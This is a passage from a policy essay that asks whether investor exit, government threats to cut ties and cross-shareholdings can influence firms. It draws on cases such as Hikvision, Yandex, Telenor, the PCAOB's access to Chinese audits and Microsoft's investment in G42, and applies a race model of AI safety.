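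Hikvision had information that would have answered the investors' questions. The lawyer, Pierre-Richard Prosper, had been America's ambassador for war crimes issues. IPVM, a surveillance trade publication, found that neither his law firm nor Hikvision had released his report. Hikvision's public account of it was one sentence, which quoted him as finding that the company had not knowingly or intentionally abused human rights. In 2023 IPVM obtained a recording of Prosper speaking to Hikvision's business partners in Australia. According to Axios' *Hikvision internal review found contracts targeted Uyghurs* (2023), he said that the Moyu contract had named Uyghurs as a group to watch, and that his team had told Hikvision, "This is a problem." Hikvision had therefore known since at least 2020 that its critics were at least partly right, and shareholders had not learned this by asking the company.

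Norway's fund had sold its shares in Hikvision by September 2020, so the fund's ethics council withdrew its recommendation to exclude the company. Hikvision hardly needed the fund, since the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group kept its 41.6% stake.

Hikvision's conduct did eventually improve. In December 2024 it announced that it had ended all five contracts, as Reuters (2024) reported. It had committed to operate the systems for 11 to 21 years and left after seven. It later told Norway's Council on Ethics that it was no longer involved, even though the fund no longer held shares.

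The timing suggests that the US government did more than investors to end the contracts. They ended five years after Norway's first letter and four years after the Norwegian and Danish funds had sold, but only about twenty months after the US government put the five subsidiaries that held the contracts on the Entity List. The US communications regulator had also stopped approving new Hikvision products for sale in America in November 2022. Hikvision had much more to lose from restrictions on its sales and supplies than from losing a shareholder with a 0.32% stake. The contracts may still have ended for another reason, such as local governments not paying their bills.

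Hikvision remained involved in the surveillance after the contracts ended. Kondi (2026), in *Monitoring the Frontier*, examined Chinese government purchasing records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong for the research group C4ADS. She found that Hikvision is still a major manufacturer of the surveillance equipment used in those projects, much of which reaches the police through domestic distributors. IPVM's *Hikvision Uyghur Detection Investigated By The China Project* describes a $6 million government contract that specified software for recognising Uyghurs, years after Hikvision first said it had stopped selling such software. Hikvision (2025) says that in 2024 it joined the UN Global Compact, a voluntary pledge on human rights and other matters. An investor would see more progress in the company's policies than in the purchasing records.

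Supporters of exit could say that the funds left too quietly to test whether exit works. Norway's sale never became a formal exclusion, which other investors might have followed. But a more public exit might not have done much. Bauerle Danzman (2024) argues in *Statement for the Record before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that withdrawing passive money is the kind of restriction least likely to reduce what Chinese surveillance and military firms can do, because the firms can use other investors' money just as well.

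### Yandex and the part that left

Yandex runs Russia's dominant search engine and makes some of the country's best-known AI models. Until 2024 its parent was a Dutch company listed on Nasdaq, with many Western shareholders. Nasdaq suspended trading in the shares days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The European Union then sanctioned co-founder Arkady Volozh, partly because Yandex promoted state media in its search results, and he resigned as chief executive.

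In November 2022, Yandex was planning to move its most promising new technologies abroad and sell most of its Russian business, according to *'Russia's Google' wants to sell its Russian businesses and flee the country* (Gordon, 2022). The sale took until July 2024. The Kremlin was heavily involved, and Russian officials demanded a 50% discount from foreign sellers, TechSpot reports. If the final price of $5.4 billion was half of what the business was worth, shareholders in Yandex's Dutch parent company gave up about another $5 billion.

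According to The Moscow Times (2024), the buyers were Yandex managers and several Russian investors, including a fund controlled by the oil company Lukoil, and none was under Western sanctions at the time. They took on more than 95% of the old company's revenue, assets and employees. The Kremlin's spokesman welcomed the deal because Russian managers would remain the main owners, according to Value The Markets' *Tech company Yandex is selling Russian operations for $5 billion*. The Star's *Yandex split finalised as Russian assets sold in $5.4 billion deal* (2024) reports that around 100 shareholders sued over what they called discriminatory terms.

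Yandex's conduct doesn't seem to have changed much when its ownership did, mainly because the foreign owners had already lost most of their influence. From 2019, a foundation that Yandex had created to reassure the Kremlin could veto certain deals and transfers of Russians' personal data. Russian law had restricted which sources Yandex's news service could show, and in 2022 Yandex sold that service to VK, a state-controlled rival. Yandex's voice assistant was already giving evasive answers about the war in Ukraine in 2023, when the parent company was still Dutch.

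Yandex has resisted some government demands under both sets of owners. A Moscow court fined it in 2023 for refusing to give user data to the security service, and another reportedly fined it in 2025, after the sale, over data from its smart-home system. But the fines were trivial, and outsiders can't see how much data Yandex hands over, so this is weak evidence that any of its resistance survived the sale.

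Yandex's approach to releasing AI models, which is closer to the conduct that matters here, did not obviously change either. It published the weights of a 100-billion-parameter language model in June 2022, under the Dutch parent, and those of a much smaller one in 2025, under the Russian owners. Neither decision appears to have involved shareholders.

The remaining company, now called Nebius Group, kept four businesses outside Russia: cloud computing, data labelling, self-driving cars and educational technology. Volozh returned as chief executive after the EU lifted its sanctions on him in March 2024, according to MediaPost's *Yandex Split Final, Russian Assets Sold In $5.4B Deal*. PYMNTS's *Yandex Finalizes $5.4 B Asset Split, Marking Major Corporate Exit* reports that Nebius set out to become a leading European supplier of computing power to AI developers. Its shares returned to Nasdaq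 in October 2024, and Nvidia joined a $700 million investment in the company that December. In 2025, Microsoft agreed to rent computing power from Nebius for at least $17.4 billion.

Nebius complicates the choice between voice and exit, because some of Yandex's engineers and technology left along with the investors. Western shareholders, customers and governments now have far more influence over those engineers than they did when the engineers worked for Yandex, which had to satisfy Moscow. But the engineers and other staff who left made up less than 5% of Yandex's workforce, and they could go only because Russia allowed the company to split. After the Manus case, China seems unlikely to allow a leading AI lab to split in this way.

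### A phone network and an oil field

The Western investors who left SenseTime and Hikvision had owned only small stakes. Telenor and Talisman had much more control over what they sold, so their departures should be a better test of whether a buyer keeps the previous owner's standards.

Telenor, which is majority-owned by the Norwegian state, ran one of Myanmar's largest mobile networks, with about 18 million customers. It protected its customers by publishing the government's orders to block websites or cut off the internet, and by refusing to switch on equipment that would let the authorities listen to calls in real time.

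Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021. Telenor published the new regime's orders for about two weeks, then said it could no longer do so. It refused to activate the interception equipment, partly because that would have broken European and Norwegian sanctions. The army reportedly barred senior telecoms executives from leaving the country without permission. In July Telenor agreed to sell the network for $105 million to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment firm. The regime insisted on a local partner, and a majority stake went to Shwe Byain Phyu, a Burmese conglomerate with military links. The sale closed in March 2022, and the network became ATOM.

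Neither protection seems to have survived. ATOM has no public record of government orders like Telenor's, and its main owner has little reason to refuse the army. The new owners also received Telenor's records of who had called whom, and from where. More than 470 Burmese civil society groups had complained about the sale for that reason.

Telenor could not have gone on protecting its customers by staying. It stopped publishing the orders it received while it still owned the network. After the coup it also gave the regime customer data, on more than 1,200 people according to a legal claim that campaigners announced against it in 2025. If it had stayed, it would eventually have had to activate the interception equipment or see its employees punished for refusing. Another option was to destroy the call records before leaving, but Telenor said this would have broken local law and endangered its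 staff.

Talisman Energy, a Canadian oil company, bought a quarter of Sudan's main oil consortium in 1998, during a civil war. The other partners were state companies from China, Malaysia and Sudan. Human rights groups said the Sudanese government was driving people off their land to make way for oil and spending the revenue on weapons. In 2000 a mission sent by the Canadian government found that Sudanese military aircraft had used the consortium's airstrip at Heglig.

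Talisman responded to the criticism by getting the consortium to adopt a code of ethics, paying for clinics and wells, complaining to the government about the airstrip, and publishing annual reports on its conduct in Sudan, which outside auditors checked. None of this stopped the war or the displacement, but it gave outsiders information and someone to complain to.

Churches and pension funds campaigned for investors to sell their shares in Talisman, and members of the US Congress tried to bar oil companies operating in Sudan from American stock markets. Talisman's shares traded at a discount. In October 2002 the company agreed to sell its stake in Sudan to the overseas arm of India's Oil and Natural Gas Corporation for C$1.2 billion, and its chief executive said that shareholders had grown tired of following events there. The sale closed the following March.

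Oil production continued after Talisman sold its stake, but the audited reports stopped. The Indian government held most of the shareholder votes in the Indian company, which faced no comparable pressure from its shareholders. Nobody was publishing checks on the consortium's code of ethics after the sale, so it's hard to say whether the code had any effect. The north–south war ended with a peace agreement in 2005, but negotiations had begun before Talisman sold, so the change of ownership deserves little credit.

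### Would it have been better to stay?

The clearest loss of protection came in Myanmar, where Telenor owned the whole business and its own managers decided which orders to refuse. Talisman, which owned a quarter of its consortium, could publish information and lobby but couldn't close an airstrip. Norway's fund, which owned 0.32% of Hikvision, couldn't get its questions answered. The hypothetical American fund with half a percent of Moonshot would be in a position much closer to the Norwegian fund's than to Telenor's, unless it had negotiated rights beyond its shareholding.

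Bauerle Danzman notes that in China, investors often exercise control and influence informally, so the size of a stake and the rights in a contract may not show how much influence an investor has. A venture partner whom the founder trusts might achieve more than Norway's fund did. But the same informality makes it hard to find out whether SenseTime's American backers ever achieved anything. The only plausible example is the exits from Xinjiang ventures in 2018 and 2019.

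Comparing conduct before and after a sale also overstates the sale's effect. Telenor's customers were much safer in 2020 than in 2023, but most of that difference came from the coup. The proper comparison is between ATOM under its new owners and the network Telenor would have run in 2023 under the army's orders. Telenor's network would probably have been somewhat better, since the company might have contested individual requests, but a Norwegian state company would then have been serving the regime. Talisman had this problem from the start, because its oil helped pay for the war.

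Whether keeping a stake in an AI lab would make an investor complicit depends on what the lab is doing. If a developer tests its models poorly, an investor who stays can reasonably hope to improve the testing, and most of the harm has yet to happen. An investor in a company that runs cameras for detention camps is helping to fund harm that is already taking place. The case for staying and pressing for change is therefore stronger for frontier safety than it was for Hikvision, although it still requires a developer that listens to its investors.

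Exit might also scare other firms into behaving better, but in most of these cases the party that left bore the cost. Yandex's foreign shareholders lost about half the value of the Russian business, and Telenor had written off its Burmese network entirely before it found a buyer. SenseTime's listing was delayed by about two weeks. Zhipu and MiniMax still listed in Hong Kong four years later, and there is no evidence that either changed how it tests its models for fear of the same treatment.

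Sudan is the best case for deterrence. The Swedish company Lundin and the Austrian company OMV sold their main Sudanese oil interests soon after Talisman did. Two former Lundin executives went on trial in Stockholm in 2023 on charges of complicity in Sudanese war crimes, which they deny. Western oil companies clearly learned that Sudan was dangerous for them. But the buyers were again Malaysian and Indian state companies, which had less to fear from Western shareholders and courts. The campaign had more effect on which companies produced Sudan's oil than on the industry's conduct there.

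## Does threatening to cut ties achieve more than cutting them?

Threatening to cut ties should achieve more than cutting them, provided the firm values what it would lose, because an investor or government that has only made a threat can still offer to keep the tie. Once Norway's wealth fund had sold its shares in Hikvision, it had nothing left to offer the company in return for an answer. The United States has used threats to cut ties to win concessions from Chinese regulators and from an AI company in Abu Dhabi, though neither concession clearly covered how anyone tests or releases AI models.

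### When does a firm give in?

A simple condition, offered as an illustration with invented numbers, shows what a threat needs. A firm complies with a demand when

p × V > c

V is how much more the tie is worth to the firm than the next-best source. The firm puts the chance that the other side will carry out the threat at p, and complying would cost the firm c.

Suppose access to American investors is worth $60 million more to a Chinese AI developer than the best alternative. Washington threatens to end that access unless the developer lets outsiders test its models before release. The developer thinks a refusal has a 50% chance of leading to a ban, and it expects the testing to cost $20 million, mostly through delay. Refusing would cost it 0.5 × $60 million = $30 million on average, so it agrees to the tests.

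Now suppose a state fund offers to replace most of what the Americans provide, and V falls to $15 million. Refusing the tests then costs the developer only $7.5 million on average, so it refuses. Making the threat more credible wouldn't help, because even if a ban were certain, it would cost the developer $15 million, which is less than the tests would cost.

This version assumes that a firm that complies is safe. If the government might impose the ban anyway, the firm compares the chance of a ban if it refuses with the chance if it complies:

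(p if it refuses − p if it complies) × V > c

If those chances are 0.5 and 0.3, complying gains the developer only 0.2 × 60 = $12 million, so it refuses. The government's promise therefore has to be as believable as its threat. American investment policy gives Chinese firms some reason to doubt such a promise. Under the Treasury's October proposal, a developer that had kept its training runs below 10²⁵ operations so that Americans could still invest would get no credit for doing so.

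An unconditional ban sets both chances at 1, so the difference between them is zero and the firm gains nothing by complying, however much it wants the money. The October proposal is such a ban.

Under a ban with stated terms for removal, the firm complies if the chance that the government will lift the ban in return, multiplied by V, exceeds c. If that chance is 0.5 and V is still $60 million, the ban is as persuasive as the original threat. But V will probably fall, because a firm that has lost its American investors will look for others. If after a year V is down to $35 million, the offer is worth only $17.5 million and the firm turns it down. A government that wants to bargain therefore does better to state its terms before it imposes the ban.

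### What the sanctions record shows

Researchers have studied economic sanctions between governments far more than threats against AI firms. The best-known early count is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the target did what the other side wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They counted a case as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. About a third of sanctions met that test, both in the 1990 edition and in the larger 2007 one.

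*Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), by the political scientist Robert Pape, re-examined the 40 successes in the 1990 edition and accepted only five. Pape argued that military force had settled 18 of the others, the target never conceded in eight, six were trade disputes, and three were too unclear to judge. That left an overall success rate below 5%. Elliott replied that sanctions can contribute to an outcome even when force does too. Pape excluded trade disputes because he was interested in political goals. But a company weighing the cost of a testing requirement against the value of foreign capital may behave more like a government in a trade dispute than one told to give up territory.

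Both counts focus on sanctions that governments imposed. *Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes a dataset that also includes threats. Of its 1,412 cases, 567 never went beyond a threat, and nearly half concern trade alone. The success rate depends heavily on how success is defined.

| What counts as success | Share of all cases | Share of cases with a known outcome |
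|---|---|---|
| The target gave in, wholly or partly | 27.2% | 37.5% |
| The same, plus negotiated settlements | 40.8% | 56% |
| Coders judged that the side making the demand did better | 32.2% | 44% |

The case totals don't establish that threats work better than imposed sanctions. On the broadest definition of success, 262 of the 567 cases that ended at the threat stage succeeded (46%), compared with 314 of the 845 cases in which sanctions were imposed (37%). But many of the imposed sanctions must have followed a failed threat, and the 46% figure leaves those failures out. If every imposed sanction followed a failed threat, threats succeeded in only 262 of 1,412 cases, or 19%. The true success rate for threats lies somewhere between 19% and 46%.

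They do show that anyone who studies only imposed sanctions misses nearly half the successes. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, explained that a government that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has good reason to concede before they start. Sanctions then fall mainly on governments that didn't yield to the threat, so they look less effective than they are. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the observed cases are not typical of all cases.

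Suppose a government threatens to cut ties with 100 firms. The 40 that value those ties most comply at once. The government cuts off the other 60, and 12 of them give in later. A researcher who looks only at the 60 firms it cut off would find a success rate of 20%, although the policy changed the conduct of 52 of the 100 firms.

Drezner expected most successes to come at the threat stage. In Morgan and colleagues' data, 45% did, so the prediction was only partly right. Selection can also make threats look more effective than they are, since governments may avoid making threats they expect to fail, and newspapers may never report private threats that fail.

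More recent estimates of how often imposed sanctions succeed are close to the old ones. In the Global Sanctions Database, about 35% of the aims behind sanctions were completely achieved (New York Times, 2022). Walentek and colleagues (2021) found in *Success of Economic Sanctions Threats* that threats were much more effective when the sanctions would cost the target more. Threats also did better relative to imposed sanctions when the target was more certain of the other side's resolve, and when backing down would embarrass the leaders who made the threat. The first result corresponds to a high V and the other two to a high p.

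Morgan and colleagues also found that 51% of sanctions by several countries succeeded, compared with 31% of those by one country, counting a case as a success only if the target gave in. One likely reason is that the target has fewer alternatives when several countries act together. If European and Gulf funds can still invest in a Chinese lab, a threat from the United States alone puts less of the lab's funding at risk.

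The relationship between the two governments may matter even more. In *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, Drezner (1998) argued that governments consider future disputes when they make and answer threats. A government that expects many future disputes with a rival is more willing to use sanctions against it, but the rival is more reluctant to concede, since a concession now could weaken it in the next dispute. Friendly governments worry about this less. By that reasoning, Washington should find it easier to get safety terms from a company in Abu Dhabi than from one in Beijing.

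### How American inspectors got into Chinese audits

American inspectors once got a large concession from Beijing. In 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal, Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of every company listed in the United States, including foreign ones. China refused to let the inspectors in, citing sovereignty and state secrets. A 2013 agreement on sharing documents changed little.

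In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, admitted to inventing about $300 million of sales. That December Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which turned the old request into a threat. If the PCAOB found that a foreign government was blocking its inspections, companies that used the affected auditors would have to make extra disclosures in their annual reports, according to the SEC, the US securities regulator. After three such years in a row, the SEC would have to ban trading in their shares.

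In December 2021 the PCAOB formally found that authorities in mainland China and Hong Kong were blocking its full access to Chinese firms' audit papers. Hundreds of Chinese companies faced removal from American exchanges, according to Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms*.

The two sides signed an agreement in August 2022, and more than 30 American staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong testing it. They chose two firms to inspect, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong, without consulting the Chinese government. According to TMTPost, they saw complete work papers, could keep whatever they needed, and could interview anyone involved in the audits. China also dropped a 2009 rule that such inspections should rely mainly on Chinese regulators.

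Beijing didn't give up everything. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They may have had other reasons, but their departure meant that the Americans would no longer have grounds to inspect some of the most sensitive audits. That made it easier for Beijing to concede the rest.

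On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB withdrew its finding. The board said that the leverage Congress had given it had secured the access (PCAOB, 2022). It has an interest in saying so, but the timing supports it. According to the *Statement on PCAOB’s Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms* (2022), full compliance had taken "more than 15 years and an act of Congress".

The inspectors have since used their access. Their first reports, published in May 2023, identified serious flaws in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits they inspected and three of the four from PwC Hong Kong. That November the board fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to PCAOB's *All International Updates*. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the board permanently barred a Hong Kong firm over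 audits of companies including Luckin. At the end of 2025 the board still had no finding of obstruction in effect, so the access had lasted at least three years.

The threat met the bargaining condition well. Chinese companies listed in America were worth around $1 trillion, and Hong Kong could not easily have absorbed all of them at once. The law gave the SEC little choice about carrying out the ban, so p was high, and Congress raised it further in late December 2022 by cutting the three years to two. The promise was also believable, since the finding that triggered the ban would end once the inspectors got in. The threat remains because the board has to reconsider at least once a year whether China is obstructing it, as PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* explains.

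This is the best evidence that a conditional threat to cut off access to American capital can make China accept foreign inspection. Outside testers of AI models would want much the same rights, including the freedom to choose what they examine and to interview the staff who did the work. But the inspectors were applying existing auditing standards, and AI developers have no equally settled standard for dangerous capabilities. Beijing would probably also guard an unreleased model more closely than a retailer's accounts.

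The bigger difference is how much the companies need American exchanges. Hundreds of Chinese companies already depended on them in 2022, but Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong, and DeepSeek is preparing to list in Shanghai. Even a credible threat to keep these labs out of New York would put little pressure on them.

### Microsoft's investment in G42

G42, an AI and cloud-computing company in Abu Dhabi, is the best-known case of an AI firm that accepted conditions with a foreign investment. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). G42 used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and held stakes in Chinese technology firms. In 2022 US intelligence agencies learned that G42 technology had reached Huawei and helped extend the range of Chinese air-to-air missiles, according to a Financial Times report summarised by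 Middle East Eye.

The following year the CIA sent a veteran officer to Abu Dhabi to judge whether G42 could be trusted. Emirati officials learned through him what Washington wanted changed, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. DIGITIMES reported that G42 could face American sanctions if it refused and get Nvidia chips if it agreed. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, announced G42's choice, saying, "We cannot work with both sides" (Fortune, 2023).

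Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati AI firm G42 in April 2024. According to Microsoft (2024), it received a minority stake and a board seat for its president, Brad Smith, and both firms signed a binding Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement that they had developed with the American and Emirati governments. GZERO Media's *Biden, Microsoft, and the United Arab Emirates* cites a New York Times report that the Biden administration had "largely orchestrated" the deal.

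Most of the leverage over G42 came from American export licences. Microsoft's money can't have persuaded G42, because Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees some of the world's largest sovereign wealth funds, which could easily have supplied the $1.5 billion. The funds could not supply American chips, which had no equal substitute, and Washington decided who received them. Microsoft's investment did give the two sides a contract and put an American on the board.

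The agreement deals more with security than with safety. The companies do not appear to have published its full text, but Microsoft (2025) lists the subjects it covers, and the first four rows of this table follow that list.

| Subject | What it mainly prevents | Does it change how G42 handles AI risks? |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and physical security | Theft of chips, data and models | Yes, in how it secures its systems |
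| Export controls and technology transfer | American technology reaching China | Only indirectly |
| Checks on customers' identity | Banned or dangerous users renting computing power | Possibly, if it screens for misuse |
| Data protection and "responsible AI" | Privacy breaches and other harms | Unclear, because the term is so broad |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities before release | Release of a dangerous model | Not listed |
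| Reports of serious AI incidents | Concealment of accidents | Not listed |

The companies' press release, *Microsoft Invests $1.5 Billion in Abu Dhabi’s G42 to Accelerate AI Development* (PR Newswire, 2024), promises "world-leading standards in AI safety and security", and the unpublished text may include testing. But when the White House adviser Tarun Chhabra welcomed the deal in June 2024, his stated reason was that it pushed out Huawei, according to *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment* (Lim, 2024). The case is good evidence that a government can change how a foreign AI firm secures its technology and whom it works with, but not that the same pressure would change how a firm tests or releases its models.

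It is also unclear how fully G42 cut its Chinese ties. Its China fund held stakes in units of companies such as ByteDance and JD.com. Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi Investment Firm Lunate Takes On AI Firm G42's China Fund* (2024) reported in July that Lunate had taken over the fund's management. Lunate and G42 belong to the same sheikh's business empire. If G42 met an American demand by moving assets to a sister company, it gave up much less than Washington had intended. Developers could evade a safety condition in a similar way. One that had agreed to outside tests of its own models could, for example, release a risky model through an affiliate.

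G42 has since received much of what it wanted. Under President Biden, Microsoft got licences that let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of another 60,400, on condition of stricter safeguards. Smith said in Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* that meeting the cybersecurity and physical security terms would open the way for others. Two months later the Commerce Department let G42 itself buy 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips.

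In July 2026 the department went further and allowed two UAE-based AI companies to receive advanced chips without a licence, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* identifies them as G42 and its subsidiary Core42. To keep their status, they have to become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again. This expiry date preserves some American leverage, because the companies could still lose their licence-free access to chips.

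Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* suggests that the approvals and other decisions that benefited the UAE may have been favours. Four days before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, an entity tied to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for about $500 million. The Democrats count at least ten such decisions after the purchase. The White House has denied any conflict of interest. The Democrats are partisan and the timing doesn't prove their case, but if they are right, G42 learned that it could get chips without improving its conduct, which would weaken any condition Washington attached later.

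### Chokepoints and alternatives

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains why a few governments can make such strong threats. It argues that global networks for money and information tend to run through a small number of hubs. A government with legal power over a hub, and the institutions to use it, can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off (the "chokepoint effect").

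Their main financial example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative through which banks send one another payment instructions. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, and many of its banks were reconnected the next year. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, although international inspectors had found that Iran was complying, and SWIFT suspended Iranian banks again. The chokepoint helped win a concession, but the episode also gave other governments reason to doubt that conceding would protect them.

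A common objection is that a government weakens a chokepoint by using it, because the targets build alternatives. Russia began developing its own payment-messaging system in 2014, and China launched a system for cross-border payments in yuan in 2015. But alternatives don't always work well. INSTEX, a channel European governments set up in 2019 to trade with Iran despite American sanctions, completed one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023.

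In the bargaining condition, alternatives lower V. Suppose that each time Washington carries out a threat, other firms take over a quarter of the tie's remaining value. V falls from $60 million to $45 million and then to about $34 million. At a p of 0.5 and a cost of $20 million, the threat still works after one use but fails after two. However, Clifton Morgan, one of the researchers behind the threat data, told The New York Times that enforcing sanctions can make later threats more credible. If carrying out the threat twice raised p to 0.7, it would still narrowly work, because 0.7 × $34 million is nearly $24 million. A government has to carry out some threats to be believed, but each time it does, it may reduce the value of the tie it could threaten to cut next.

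American venture capital was never much of a chokepoint for the leading Chinese labs, which raised about $40 billion in 2026, apparently with little of it. American-designed chips are much closer to one. DeepSeek's second funding round allows a rough comparison. If American investors had been free to join and had pushed the valuation up by 5%, DeepSeek could have raised the same 105.5 billion yuan by selling a slightly smaller stake, saving about 5 billion yuan. If it could have spent the 105.5 billion yuan on Nvidia servers at normal prices, it would have got extra hardware worth over 400 billion yuan in China.

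Both figures are generous guesses, and DeepSeek wouldn't have spent everything on servers. But access to chips is plausibly worth dozens of times as much to such a lab as access to American shareholders. If Washington offered chips, the lab might agree to outside testing that it would refuse if only investment were at stake. The chips would also speed up the lab's work, though, and undo much of what the export controls now achieve. China has been trying to replace foreign chips since before the 2022 controls, so this leverage may weaken whether or not Washington uses it.

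### Could the COINS Act carry safety conditions?

The COINS Act gives the US government several powers it could use to set conditions. The most promising is the national-interest waiver, to which the Treasury could attach a testing requirement. If the Treasury granted the waiver one year at a time, a Chinese developer would have to continue the tests to keep its investors. The PCAOB's regular reviews and the expiry date for G42 work roughly this way.

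According to Egan, Leiter and colleagues in *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified*, the act also allows for a public list of restricted companies, with a process for adding and removing them. A list with a published removal process is close to a ban with stated terms for lifting it. But the restrictions depend on a company's nationality and technology, so a developer currently couldn't get off the list by improving its tests. The Treasury would need to add a criterion based on conduct, which might require Congress's permission.

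Notification is less promising. The Treasury could add questions about testing and security to the notifications that investors file, but AI deals would no longer be notifiable under the October proposal. Rhodium Group lists ordinary chips and some data-centre connections among what would remain notifiable, so the questions would mostly cover hardware makers.

Another part of the act makes it harder for investors to bargain with companies. Americans who own shares in companies on the military-industrial list could keep them until now, but will have to sell them within a period the Treasury has yet to set. An asset manager that has to sell can't offer to keep its shares if the company behaves better.

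The Treasury may not have the staff to check safety conditions either. Egan and colleagues note that Congress authorised up to $150 million for the outbound programme, but the Treasury is currently requesting less than $10 million and seven new civilian employees. Seven new employees could hardly judge whether a frontier model had passed a test for biological weapons risk, so they would have to rely on specialists elsewhere in government or on outside testers, as Microsoft and G42 rely on auditing standards to show that they are keeping their agreement.

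A waiver would also need Beijing's cooperation. Chinese regulators reportedly require approval for American investment in leading labs, and they might see American safety terms as foreign interference. They let American inspectors read Chinese audit papers, but only when refusing would have gotten hundreds of Chinese companies delisted from American exchanges. A waiver for one venture fund would give them much less reason to agree.

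## Do shared financial stakes weaken the incentive to race?

Shared financial stakes might make AI firms more cautious even without shareholder pressure or government threats. If an American lab and a Chinese lab each owned part of the other, the one that came second would still collect some of the winner's profits, so both would have less reason to skimp on safety to come first. If this is right, bans on cross-border investment remove a reason for caution as well as a way to influence firms.

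### A two-firm example

Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth 100, and the first to build a very capable AI system takes all of it. If neither owns a stake in the other, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing, a gap of 100. If each owns 10% of the other, the winner keeps 90 and the loser gets 10, a gap of 80. If each owns 40%, they get 60 and 40, a gap of 20.

The example assumes that the labs are equally matched and that the prize is the same size whoever wins. It also assumes that managers act for all their shareholders except the rival, and expect the winner to honour the loser's stake.

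It also counts each payment only once. At 40%, the winner owns part of the loser, so some of the loser's 40 flows back to the winner, and some of that flows to the loser again. With a stake of x, adding up all these payments gives

gap = 100 × (1 − x) / (1 + x)

which is 82 at 10% and 43 at 40%. The simpler figures of 80 and 20 would be exact if the labs signed a contract to split the prize instead of swapping shares.

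If only one lab owns part of the other, only the owner loses less by coming second. Google, which makes the Gemini models, owned 14% of Anthropic and had no voting rights there, according to court filings that The New York Times reported in March 2025. In the example, Google would get 100 if it won and 14 if Anthropic did, but Anthropic would still get nothing if Google won. Both companies have kept releasing stronger models since then. A stake of that size evidently doesn't stop a race, though nobody knows how fast the companies would have moved without it.

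### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model

The best-known model of how racing affects safety is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a weaker team can beat a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is low, the teams' safety choices affect who wins more than their capabilities do.

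A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, s × e / μ = 1/n, which gives

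s = μ / (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. Halving enmity therefore doubles the level of safety, until the teams are taking every precaution.

The paper suggests reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. It never mentions ownership, so treating a cross-holding as lower enmity is an inference, but the payoffs fit the model. If each lab owns 10% of the other, the loser gets a ninth of what the winner gets, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.89. The table applies the model's formulas to two teams, with μ = 1.

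| Each lab's stake in the other | Enmity | Risk if teams know nobody's capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 10% | 0.89 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 40% | 0.33 | 0% | 50% | 30% |

With the fuller accounting, a 40% stake gives an enmity of 0.6 and risks of 17%, 58% and 48%. Large stakes still reduce the risk a lot, but they don't eliminate it.

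Small stakes could even do harm if they come with information, so a silent shareholding would be safer than one with a board seat. In this model, teams that know more about each other take more risks, because a team that knows it has a close rival cuts corners to stay ahead. If two labs that knew neither their own capability nor each other's swapped 10% stakes and learned both, the risk would rise from 50% to 63%.

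*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about information because its two firms can respond to each other over time. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival reacts, so secrecy makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. This setup seems closer to how real labs compete, since they release new models every few months and watch each other.

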